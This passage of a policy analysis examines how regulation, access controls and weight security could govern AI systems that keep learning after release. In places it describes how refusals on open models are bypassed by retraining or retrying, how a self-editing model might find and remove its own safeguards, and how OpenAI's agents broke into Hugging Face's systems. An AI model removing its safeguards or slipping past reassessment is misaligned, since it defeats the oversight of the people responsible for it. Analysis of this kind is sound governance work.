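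Schnurr gives harder examples. A retailer's personnel department retrains such a tool on the past year's applications, and its accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups. The department lowers the score that puts a candidate on the shortlist, without changing the code or the data. The vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer one. Whether any of these changes counts as substantial depends largely on what the vendor wrote in the first assessment, so vendors have a reason to describe the permitted changes as broadly as possible.

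Even a well-drafted plan can leave out the effects of one system on another. In Schnurr's hospital example, one AI system estimates how risky an operation is, and its vendor updates it under a plan declared in advance, making it more accurate for elderly patients. A second vendor's system uses the risk scores to decide how quickly to alert nurses after surgery, but that vendor tested it on the old scores. The second system's alerts may get worse although nobody has changed it. If each system is judged separately, neither vendor has made a substantial modification.

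None of this applies yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, the high-risk duties begin on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* says the rules will cover systems already in service on those dates only if their design later changes significantly. A system that entered service in November 2027 and then changed only by learning might therefore stay outside the rules for years. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification. Schnurr suggests that the Commission borrow from draft guidance on the EU's cybersecurity law for connected products, under which an update counts as a substantial modification if it makes new kinds of attack possible or known ones more likely.

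At the end of 2022, the US Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit power to approve planned changes to a medical device along with the device itself. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes, how each will be developed and tested, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The FDA's guidance allows for changes that software makes automatically and for devices that adapt differently at different hospitals, which is a modest precedent for local learning. FDA staff review the limits on these changes before the device goes on sale. Under the AI Act, the provider carries out the assessment itself for most sensitive uses, so the limits might get no outside review until something goes wrong.

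Both approaches work only if someone can list the changes. A program that detects irregular heartbeats has one job and a correct answer for each recording, so its maker can promise that it will keep finding at least 95% of cases. The maker of a general-purpose assistant can't write a comparable list. Schnurr points out that such systems have no initial conformity assessment to compare later versions with. Their use can also become high-risk gradually, for example when personnel staff start asking an office assistant to compare candidates, though no one decided to use it for hiring.

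UN Regulation 156, which the EU has applied to all new cars since July 2024, covers the manufacturer's process for updating software. The manufacturer must identify the versions of any software that matters for the vehicle's approval, check before each update whether it affects anything the approval covers, and go back to the authority if it does. The certificate for the process lasts at most three years. Rules like these would suit a provider that updates one shared model every few hours, because each version would have a number and a test record. They fit poorly when every copy changes by itself, because nobody issues an update.

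### The one-third rule

The European Commission's guidelines treat general-purpose models differently. The original provider's later changes never make a new model. Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or large-scale risks. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Orrick notes that the final text explicitly limits this test to downstream companies.

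Consider a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for which the one-third line is 10²⁵. One user's copy learns from daily use with 10¹⁸ FLOP a day, about 17 minutes of work for a data-centre chip. The copy reaches the line after

10²⁵ ÷ 10¹⁸ = 10⁷ days, or about 27,000 years.

If ten million people have copies like this, together they use 10²⁵ FLOP in a day. But the rule applies to each modifier separately, so no user ever becomes the provider of a new model.

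The Commission reasons that the compute needed for a given modification grows with the size of the model, and that a modification above the threshold can be expected to change the model significantly. That seems fair, but the rule also depends on smaller modifications seldom changing a model much, which is harder to defend. The self-editing experiment by Fan and colleagues used around 10¹⁹ FLOP, so a million such sessions together would fit below the threshold in this example.

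Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, describe a commercial example. The information company Thomson Reuters retrained an open-weight model, Qwen3.5, for legal, tax and journalistic work. They call this continual learning, but engineers ran the training, so the model wasn't learning from use. The final run took three weeks and cost less than $450,000 in chip time. By the company's own tests, the model's average score rose from 73.0 to 78.5. Its political neutrality score rose from 51.5 to 97.3, while coding and robustness fell by four and six points. A regulator would presumably want to know about changes of this size, in either direction.

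It is hard to say whether the run crossed the line. The team never had more than 368 chips. If each performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second throughout the three weeks, the run used about 7 × 10²³ FLOP. That is more than a third of Qwen3.5's training compute only if the model took less than about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Someone who modifies a model often can't find out how much compute its training took. The guidelines then set the line at a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models that already carry the duties for large-scale risks, and a third of 10²³ for all others. The Thomson run would be well below the higher line and about 20 times the lower one. The same work could therefore make a company a provider or not, depending on whether the original developer has published the model's training compute.

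Becoming a provider by modifying a model isn't very burdensome in most cases. According to the European Commission's general FAQ, this outcome is exceptional, and the company has to document only its changes and the new training data. If the original model was already subject to the duties for large-scale risks, the company takes on those duties too.

If training took less compute, the threshold would fall along with it. For a model trained with 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, the threshold would be 2 × 10²¹, which one chip could reach in 23 days. The user's copy in the example would cross it after about five and a half years. But a method that trains a frontier model with so little compute would probably also let people change a finished model with very little, so even the lower threshold would miss many important changes.

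Under hosted learning, the original provider never triggers a new assessment, because everything it does counts as part of the same model. The same probably applies to separate versions for each customer. The European Commission considers control of the weights an important factor in deciding who has modified a model through an API, and in hosted learning the provider controls them. Providers of models subject to the large-scale risk duties must still assess and reduce those risks continuously throughout the model's life, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before major decisions. Providers of less compute-intensive models mostly have to keep their documentation up to date, so a system that started below 10²⁵ FLOP and learned something dangerous would face no automatic retest.

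Local learning leaves nearly all the responsibility with the original provider, because no user's modifications use a third of the original training compute, the European Commission's threshold for treating the modifier as a new provider. The Commission justifies this threshold partly on the ground that the original provider can't reasonably foresee the effects of larger modifications, which implies that it should foresee the effects of smaller ones. Evaluators don't yet know how to do that before release for an open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

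The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the criterion, which it describes as mainly forward-looking and says it may change. It is unclear whether the Commission has already changed it. In an update dated 30 July, Mayer Brown (2026) mentions guidelines on general-purpose AI published on 18 July 2026, but the known guidelines are dated 18 July 2025, so the year is probably an error. The Commission's FAQ still gave the one-third rule in April 2026, and no revised text appears to be public.

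### Triggers that the developer defines

California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide that a model has changed enough to need a new report. Each company can choose a measure that fits its technology, and outsiders can compare the choices. But each company also sets its own threshold for reporting, and the duty applies only at release. A hosted system that learns every day has no obvious release date, so its provider could treat each week's state as a new version or never declare one.

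Companies have also set their own numerical triggers. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for new evaluations after every sixfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's October 2024 policy used a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Both companies have since revised these documents, but combining a compute trigger with a time trigger is useful for learning systems.

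The hosted model from an earlier section started at 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and learns from 10 billion tokens a day. Not counting any gains from better methods, it would need another 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a fourfold increase, which would take more than eight years. A six-month trigger would require about 16 rounds of tests in that time. The time trigger would therefore prompt nearly all the tests, as one would expect if a system can change a great deal with little computation.

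### Limits on drift and logs of updates

The most direct alternative is to measure how much the system's behaviour has changed. The provider runs the same tests on the approved version and on later ones, and any score outside an agreed range triggers a new assessment. Barez suggested such a limit, along with logs of what the system has learned. The limit doesn't depend on training compute, so it works equally well for training that uses little compute and for hosted learning.

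A changed system has to be compared with the approved version. Suppose a provider compares each week's version with the previous week's and allows the refusal rate for harmful requests to fall by half a percentage point. Refusals could then fall by 26 points in a year without breaching the limit. Schnurr proposes a similar periodic check for high-risk systems, to see whether many small updates have together become a substantial modification. He also warns that this would add to the burden on companies, and he wants routine updates kept outside the regime. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would all benefit from that exemption, gave support or input to the series his paper belongs to, though he writes in a personal capacity. Even if one accepts his concern about the burden and his exemption for routine updates, the periodic check is a sensible safeguard.

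Chance also moves test scores. If a system refuses a proportion *p* of harmful requests and the provider tests it with *n* of them, the result typically varies by

√(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

If a system refuses 95% of test requests, the standard error of its measured refusal rate is about one percentage point with 500 requests and 0.2 points with 10,000. A one-point limit on changes in that rate would be meaningless with the smaller test. A provider with a separate version for each of 10,000 customers would also get false alarms. If each daily test wrongly raises an alarm one time in a thousand, ten versions that should pass will fail each day on average. This is a minor problem, because the provider can test those versions again.

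A more serious weakness is that drift limits detect only changes that somebody thought to measure. A copy that had learned to help with a pathogen might still refuse as many requests as before on a standard test. Drift tests therefore need to measure not only refusals but also dangerous abilities, and expert testers would still have to look for new ones periodically.

Logs make it possible to find out which version of a system caused harm and which earlier version to restore, though they don't prevent the harm. A useful entry would give the version, the date, the source of the new material and the latest test scores, and point to a saved checkpoint. Saving the checkpoints could be expensive. A model with 100 billion weights takes up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so saving a daily checkpoint for each of 10,000 customers would add 2,000 terabytes a day. If only an added component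 1% of that size learned, the total would be 20 terabytes a day. The log would also hold traces of customers' conversations, and privacy law might require the provider to delete some of them.

### Separating the approved model from what it learns

Keeping a fixed part and a learning part separate makes logs smaller and updates easier to undo. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) take this idea unusually far in *In-Cell Learning*. They argue that the main drawback of learning after release is "loss of certification", not computing time. Benchmark reports, safety reviews, integration tests and outside approvals all apply to one specific file. Retraining the model produces a different file, so the company must start those checks again.

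The method of Liu and colleagues relies on the way developers compress models. A 4-bit model stores each weight as one of 16 codes, so the original values have to be rounded. Suppose the available values are 0.1 apart. A stored value of 0.3 then stands for anything between 0.25 and 0.35. If training moves the weight only within that interval, say to 0.33, it still rounds to 0.3. Liu and colleagues call this interval a cell, and they add all new knowledge by moving weights within their cells. The model in service uses the adjusted weights, but the adjustments are kept in a separate file, and subtracting them restores the released model bit for bit.

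In one experiment, a model with 8 billion weights was taught six sets of facts one after another, while also practising the earlier sets. After every step, all 6.9 billion weights that the method constrained still rounded to their original codes. The model kept at least 92.8% of what it had first learned from each earlier set. But it learned new sets less and less well, and its score on a set it had just learned fell from 0.761 for the first to 0.376 for the last.

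The space inside the cells also runs out. Liu and colleagues estimate that, in a model with 1.7 billion weights, the total capacity is 2.3 to 3.4 times what the first set used. When the space is full, the operator must round the adjusted weights to new codes, which creates a new file and frees up space. Liu and colleagues treat this as a major version that the operator should announce and measure, and they call updates within the cells minor versions. This would give regulators a clear point at which the approved model ends, which a continually learning system otherwise lacks. A rule could require full tests at each major version and lighter ones in between.

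But a minor version isn't necessarily safe. Liu and colleagues explicitly do not claim that the release's validation carries over to the updated model. In one of their experiments, training had already gone badly wrong before they forced every weight back into its cell. The resulting model was useless even though every weight was within its limit. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was about 2.1 million, while a working model scored below 30. In a less extreme case, the score on one common-sense test fell by 13.7 points over a full cycle of updates. So limits on how far the weights move can't replace limits on how far the behaviour moves. The experiments also tested only the writing of facts, and nobody has shown that the approach works for skills or for learning from conversations.

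Separation has the same limits in simpler systems. An agent with fixed weights and a growing file of notes already has this separation, but its notes can still weaken its refusals, as the previous section described.

### Approvals that expire

An approval could also lapse after a set time, whether or not anybody has noticed a change. Under the AI Act, the certificates that outside inspectors issue for some high-risk systems already expire after at most five years for regulated products and four for sensitive uses. Four years is a long time for a system that learns every day. Expiry doesn't require anyone to define a substantial change, so it also covers changes that the tests miss.

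Elapsed time is a crude measure of how much a system has learned, though. An agent in a busy call centre may have more conversations in a day than one in a small office has in a year, and the customer-service agent in the previous section went from safe to unsafe within ten rounds. An approval could instead expire after a set number of learning updates or training tokens, or on a fixed date if that comes first. A provider of hosted learning could easily count both updates and tokens. It would help to start with a short approval period and extend it if retests found little drift.

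A company selling an assistant that learns on customers' own devices could stop it from learning after its approval lapses until the device downloads a newly tested version. Anyone running an open-weight model could remove that restriction. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems would still apply to some of these users, because the rules depend on what a system is used for. A hospital that lets a diagnostic model learn on its own computers is easy to identify, and if the model changed beyond its assessed limits, the hospital could become its provider and have to arrange a new assessment. A private person whose copy changes has no such duty, since the Act exempts purely personal use.

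## Can access still be controlled when capable models run on local hardware?

A duty to reassess a changed system means little unless someone can stop people from using it if it fails the reassessment. A company that runs a model on its own servers can do this because it controls who has an account and can switch the model off. Nobody can do this with a model that runs on its user's own computer. How useful access controls are therefore depends on how capable local models are and how long they take to match hosted ones.

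### What hosting lets a provider do

Every request to a hosted model passes through the provider's computers, which gives the provider several chances to intervene. It can check who a customer is before opening an account, run filters that block dangerous questions or answers, and cap how many requests a customer sends. It can also keep logs so that staff can trace an attack to an account. According to the main providers' documentation, which Ansari collected in May 2026, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, Google's standard period is 90 days, and Anthropic collects identity documents or biometric data in some circumstances.

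These checks have gaps. OpenAI lets some approved customers opt out of log storage, and one person can spread requests over many accounts. Ansari also distinguishes these checks from the full identity checks that regulators require banks to do.

A developer that releases a model's weights can no longer detect misuse, improve the safeguards when someone gets around them, ban a user or withdraw the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. These losses are permanent. Open release also benefits users, who can run the model without sending their data to anyone, adapt it to their work, and rely on it not to change or disappear.

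Hosting also allows a developer to release a model in stages. AISI reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since its testing began in 2023. According to Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance*, Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to partners in critical industries. A head start like this lets defenders of important systems find and fix flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. But one company's restriction doesn't bind others, and OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 through its API the same month.

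An open-weight developer can stage a release only by delaying the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August the Chinese company Z.ai held back the weights of its new GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, after finding that the model was very good at exploiting security flaws. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model's cyber skills. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that these were significantly weaker than those of the newest frontier models.

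A delay like this gives testers a chance to raise an alarm, but safeguards added during it may not last after release. AISI notes that people who have the weights can often reverse refusal training easily. DeepSeek's V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's hacking tasks, but testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times. Open models also get less government review. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the White House's voluntary framework covers cyber-risk reviews of certain closed models but apparently not yet of open ones.

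### Checking who rents the computers

Someone banned by a provider can download an open model and rent computers to run or retrain it. A know-your-customer rule would add a check when they rent the computers. Banks have to verify their customers' identities to make money laundering harder, and Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require cloud companies to do the same when customers use their computers to develop advanced AI. Ansari also describes later work by Heim and others, in which cloud companies would secure their systems, keep records, verify what customers report and help enforce the rules.

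In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule of this kind. It would have made American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting duty came from Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule. The proposal's status since then is unclear. The American rule on rented chips that took effect in November 2026 is an export control. To obey it, data centres must know which of their large customers are Chinese companies, so it amounts to a customer check for that one purpose.

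The banking model works well for the customers it was designed for, who rent thousands of chips for months and whom cloud companies already know by name. It would work less well if training were cheap. The run of 6 × 10²¹ FLOP in that test case would take a hundred chips about 17 hours at full speed. Thomson Reuters' retraining run cost no more than about $2.40 per chip-hour, if the company used all 368 of its chips throughout. At that price, the hundred chips would cost about $4,000. A cloud company would have no reason to investigate a customer with a clean identity and a bill of that size, and the customer could split the work among several companies. The check would still leave a record of who rented the chips, which investigators could use after an attack.

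Extending the check to inference is harder. Ansari points out that requests for answers arrive in enormous numbers, in small pieces, and often from other software, and that nobody has worked out how a know-your-customer scheme would handle them. Monitoring each request also intrudes on privacy much more than monitoring a training run. The check would also miss anyone who runs a model on a home computer, because that person isn't a cloud customer.

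### How far behind open models are

Researchers express the distance between open and closed models as a lag, the time since the best closed model performed as well as the best open one does now. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated the lag with its Capabilities Index, a score that combines the results of many benchmarks. For each day *d* between 1 January and 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and calculated

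lag on day *d* = *d* − the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better

The average gap was four months. It had been three months from January 2023 to October 2025, so this measure gives no sign that open models are catching up.

The measured lag depends on how "not significantly better" is defined. Every score is uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculated all of them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open model's best estimate has to be higher, the average lag grows to six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier. K2.6 had not caught up on the stricter test, though the two models' margins of error overlap.

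The true lag may be longer still. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. Leading companies also don't always release their best models, and the index can't include a model without public results. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compares private and public benchmarks and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that private tests may exaggerate the gap, because testers often use outside hosting companies that don't always run open models well.

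AISI measured cyber ability separately, first with 70 short tasks that range from beginner exercises to problems for someone with ten years' experience. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best models from four months before. A second test simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in this test as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it measured in 2025. CAISI independently found GLM-5.2's cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, from February, and its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December.

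The simulated networks in these tests have no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, and AISI regards them as weaker evidence than the short tasks because there are few of them. The testers made little effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the estimate of their ability is probably slightly low. The results cover only hacking and can't show whether open models will soon repeat the jump that Mythos Preview made. If the lag of four to seven months held, an open model as good as Mythos Preview would have appeared between August and November 2026, but that may not have happened. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research on the subject, puts GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch's cyber index in October, six to seven months behind.

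An attacker doesn't need the best model, though. Epoch AI also reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. Open models are also cheaper to use. AISI estimates that a full run at the simulated network costs $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro doesn't get as far, but an attacker may accept that in exchange for about 70 attempts at the same price.

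Defenders can also use these models. Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can go on to stop millions of others. The Next Web quotes a critic, Papadatos, who calls this overstated because a criminal group can change its methods in a week, while a hospital can't.

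### From open weights to a home computer

Being able to download a model isn't the same as being able to run it. The weights have to fit into the memory of the graphics cards that do the calculating:

memory needed ≈ number of weights × bytes per weight

Compression can shrink each weight to half a byte with a modest loss of quality. An Nvidia RTX 5090, the most powerful gaming card, has 32 gigabytes of memory.

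| Model | Weights | Memory at half a byte per weight | Gaming cards needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model in the self-editing experiment | 27 billion | 14 GB | 1 |
| The model in earlier examples | 100 billion | 50 GB | 2 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 44 |

The figure for Kimi K3's size comes from the investor Tunguz. A model also needs some memory for the conversation itself. At up to $2,500 each, 44 cards would cost as much as $110,000, not counting the computers to hold them. That is too much for a hobbyist but not for a university or an organised criminal group. Most people who use an open model of that size will probably use one hosted by a company, which can check accounts and keep logs if the law requires it.

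Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on one gaming card matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. EXAONE 4.0, a model with 32 billion weights from LG, scored 74% on a set of difficult science questions in July 2025, compared with 75% for OpenAI's o1 the previous December. The estimate is more than a year old, and Epoch AI doesn't seem to have updated it. It rests largely on exam-style benchmarks and on users' votes for the better of two answers. Neither is strong evidence of whether a small model can carry out a long attack by itself, and Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks.

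All of these lags were measured on models as their developers released them. If local copies improved by learning during use, the lags could be shorter than the measurements show. If training became cheap, the lag could disappear, because a small group could train its own equivalent of the newest model once the method was public. A provider's account checks would still apply to its own model, but people could get the same level of ability elsewhere.

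### Controls that need a cooperative host

Restricting access is only one way to govern a model in use. Ansari lists twenty mechanisms, of which six monitor what a system is doing, seven verify that the monitoring is truthful, and seven enforce limits. Ansari rates the readiness of each on a four-step scale. The top rating means that a major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially, and the second means that it could be ready in two or three years. The third means that it needs five to ten years of research, and the fourth means that the mechanism exists only as an idea. Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating.

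Fifteen of the twenty get the top rating, including all seven enforcement mechanisms, such as filters, rate limits and the power to shut a system down. A top rating means only that the technology is on sale, not that a regulator could rely on it. The ratings are also one person's judgement. A second rater independently scored seven of the twenty, chosen at random, agreed on five and was one step more cautious on the other two. Kappa, a statistic on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, was 0.74 when small disagreements counted for less than large ones and 0.53 when all counted equally. Ansari warns against reading much into either figure because the sample is so small.

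Ansari then assesses each mechanism against four types of adversary: the model's developer, the company that runs it, an ordinary user, and someone who retrains it or builds software around it. Each may have low, medium or high capability. The controls hold up only if the company running the model cooperates and the user isn't very capable. Output filtering, for instance, is adequate against two of the twelve combinations, partly effective against five and inadequate against five. Retraining removes the safeguards inside the model, but controls outside it can persist.

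Access controls depend on the host's cooperation because a filter is a program on the host's computer, and the host can turn it off. A host can also lie about which model it is running. Customers and regulators trust large providers not to do this because those companies have reputations and can be sued. A cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a particular answer would reduce the need for trust, but Ansari estimates that this is at least five years away. When a model runs on its user's own machine, the user is the host. Every control then works only as long as the user wants it to, and the people regulators worry about most won't want it to. Ansari's ratings cover commercial providers and treat local use as a limit on their coverage, so we can learn very little from them about local learning.

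### What learning on a local machine would take

The self-editing experiment by Fan and colleagues is the best evidence on whether a copy could improve itself without a data centre. It took a model with 27 billion weights only a few hours on one graphics chip. The model ran as it would when answering questions and wrote short programs that changed its weights, which avoided the extra computation of ordinary training. Fan and colleagues expect that anyone who can describe what a model is getting wrong may eventually be able to improve it through a conversation instead of a training run.

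The results so far fall short of that prospect. In eight sessions with a final check on reserved problems, the model withdrew its edit in five and submitted it in the other three. Two of the three submitted edits produced significant gains, of 4.0 and 6.6 points. The larger gain came from raising one setting by the same amount in every layer of a certain kind, which is much less than learning a subject.

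In another experiment, the researchers overwrote eight rows in one block of a copy's weights with random noise, and the copy then solved none of 200 test problems. The model, told only that some values were corrupt, searched the copy's weights and found one 1,397 times the typical size for its block. It capped the extreme values, and accuracy rose to 33%, against 58.5% for the undamaged model. This is limited evidence that a model could also find and remove safeguards in its own weights, because the damage stood out far more than a safeguard probably would. Anyone with the weights can already remove most safeguards by retraining, so self-editing would mainly spare them from learning how to do that.

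At two bytes per weight, the model takes up 54 gigabytes, more than a gaming card holds, so a home user would have to compress it or buy a more expensive chip. The experiment also relied on 3,000 practice maths problems with known answers, which were needed to tell good edits from bad ones. Someone who uses an assistant for letters and travel plans has no such answers to check against, but an attacker who wants better exploits can use a program to check whether they work. Local learning might therefore arrive sooner in hacking than in most ordinary work, if later experiments show that it can teach new skills at all.

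The gains would also have to build on each other from one session to the next. Fan and colleagues didn't test this, and they tried only one family of models.

The Rio Times reports that Fan and colleagues want a person to evaluate every new version a model makes of itself, for safety as well as performance, before anyone uses it. A provider can do this on its own servers, particularly because the edits are short programs that an engineer can read and undo. On a private computer, the new version would be approved by the owner, who might have wanted a more dangerous model.

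### Why hosted learning could strengthen the gate

If a hosted system learns from use, what it has learned stays on the provider's servers. Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights in January and keeps a learning version running for its own customers. By December the hosted version has eleven months of experience that the January copy lacks, and anyone who downloaded that copy would need comparable experience to match it. Even a rival that trained a model on the hosted system's answers would capture only part of what that system had learned. The lag between open and hosted systems might then grow, which would give defenders more time to prepare.

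Account checks would also have more effect. Today a banned customer can switch providers and lose little. If the customer's version had spent a year learning the business, a ban would mean losing that training, so the threat of one would deter more people. If somebody taught the system something harmful, the provider could use its logs to find the account responsible.

All this depends on learning from use bringing much larger gains than the few per cent from Cursor's loop. Gains that small wouldn't keep many people from using a free model. But if the gains were much larger, copies of an open model that learned locally might get them too, though each copy would learn from one user instead of millions.

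Hosted learning also creates difficulties for the provider. Customers who pay for a service that keeps no logs may not accept one that trains on their requests, so the provider would have to leave them out or persuade them. A provider might also hesitate longer to withdraw a model if that would erase what thousands of customers have taught it, though returning to an earlier checkpoint would often be a tolerable compromise.

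Staged access would need particular care with a system that learns from use. A provider might let vetted security companies use its system without the usual limits on hacking, and the system might get better at finding flaws as it works with them. If the provider updates one shared model from everyone's use, that skill reaches every customer, including those who would have failed the vetting. Filters might catch some of the misuse. A safer design would give the vetted companies separate versions and keep what those versions learn out of the shared model, but it would lose some of the efficiency that makes a shared model attractive.

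## What is there to protect if capability no longer sits in one weights file?

Account checks and filters work only while the provider holds every copy of its model. A thief who copied the weights could run the model elsewhere without those controls. Weight security exists to prevent this, and it assumes that most of what makes a model valuable and dangerous sits in one large file.

### Why companies guard the weights

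*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, explains why weights are worth protecting. Building a frontier model takes a great deal of data, expertise and computation, and RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The weights contain the result of that work, so anyone who steals them needs little more than computers to run the model. RAND put the cost of running it at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

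The weights are also easier to guard than most of what goes into a model. They take up terabytes, so a company has a fair chance of noticing or stopping an attempt to copy them, and few employees need to read the whole file. The design of the network is much smaller, and the many researchers and engineers who have to know it could remember it.

RAND interviewed 32 experts and described five security levels. Each includes the measures of the levels below it.

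| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Only the most trivial | Standard security products, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Most professional hackers looking for easy targets | Weights stored only on servers, guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and disloyal employees | Few people with access, and software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
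| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights kept on an isolated network except when in service |

The experts largely agreed about the first two levels but not about the top two. Some thought SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded that nobody could reach SL5 in 2024 and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, is a first attempt to turn that level into a standard for AI data centres.

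RAND's security levels are voluntary. Companies make their own commitments, mostly in safety frameworks like those Anthropic and OpenAI first published in 2023. Even under California's SB 53, each developer decides how much security is enough. The federal control on exporting some models' weights was part of the AI Diffusion Rule and disappeared with it.

### A secret short enough to remember

If training took little compute, the valuable secret would be the training method rather than the weights. In that test case, a hundred chips can train a frontier model in 17 hours, so anyone who knew the method and had suitable data could make new weights within a day.

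The hardware limit in SL4 shows how different the two secrets are. The time a thief needs is

time to copy = size ÷ permitted rate

Suppose a company lets at most one megabyte a second leave the machines that hold its weights. Copying out a terabyte, enough for about 500 billion weights at two bytes each, would take 10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 10⁶ seconds, or nearly twelve days, which gives the security staff time to notice. A 10,000-word paper, at about 60,000 characters, would take less than a tenth of a second. An engineer who had read the paper could also leave knowing its main idea, without copying any file.

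RAND returned to this problem in July 2026 with *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues), which examines how to protect the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. These exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and the most valuable ones are not necessarily the hardest to take. Experts at RAND's workshop said that an idea as compact as the attention mechanism, which is at the core of the transformer, could leak through a conversation at a party.

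Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, while a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Anyone who obtained that technique before it was published would have had an advantage in each new generation of models. But a thief needs chips, data and engineers to use a method, which currently limits who could benefit, and cheap training would remove much of that protection.

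The study's main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing up knowledge so that few people have all of it. At lower levels of security, this resembles what careful companies already do. At the highest level, staff couldn't work on the secrets remotely, would face travel restrictions and might have to live on site. Research would suffer, because researchers often need to combine ideas from different teams. The study is a weak guide to how much, since only one of its 20 experts came from AI research and most came from security.

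Secrecy also lasts only until somebody else has the same idea. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that some discoveries give an advantage for weeks and others for years. Barnett estimates that eight H100s would have been enough to develop about half of the techniques he studied, which suggests that a rival wouldn't need much hardware to catch up. A company can keep a method secret only if it finds the method first, but Byrnes expects the groundwork to come from researchers who publish their results. If a company did hide such a method, regulators would keep relying on compute thresholds without knowing that the thresholds had stopped working.

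### Restricting the research itself

The most drastic proposal is to stop people from looking for such methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. Scher, Abecassis and their co-author Barnett work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and think superintelligence could plausibly cause human extinction. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a monitored facility.

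These limits alone would not stop cheap training. A run of 6 × 10²¹ FLOP is below the point at which monitoring starts, and sixteen chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second could finish it in

6 × 10²¹ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵) = 375,000 seconds, or a little over four days.

Scher and colleagues want to restrict research largely for this reason. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. They expect that a paradigm other than deep learning would probably need far less compute, and they accept that their treaty would fail if one succeeded.

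The draft restricts research that would make general-purpose systems much more capable or greatly reduce the compute needed to train them. It also covers research on better AI chips and on training methods that avoid monitored facilities. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would stay unrestricted. An international body would classify each restricted topic as controlled, meaning governments monitor the work, or prohibited. Governments would have to prevent prohibited research in their countries and could not help anyone fund, teach or publish it.

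Governments would check compliance by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and using their intelligence services. Inspectors would also look for unapproved methods in the training runs that the treaty allows. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research.

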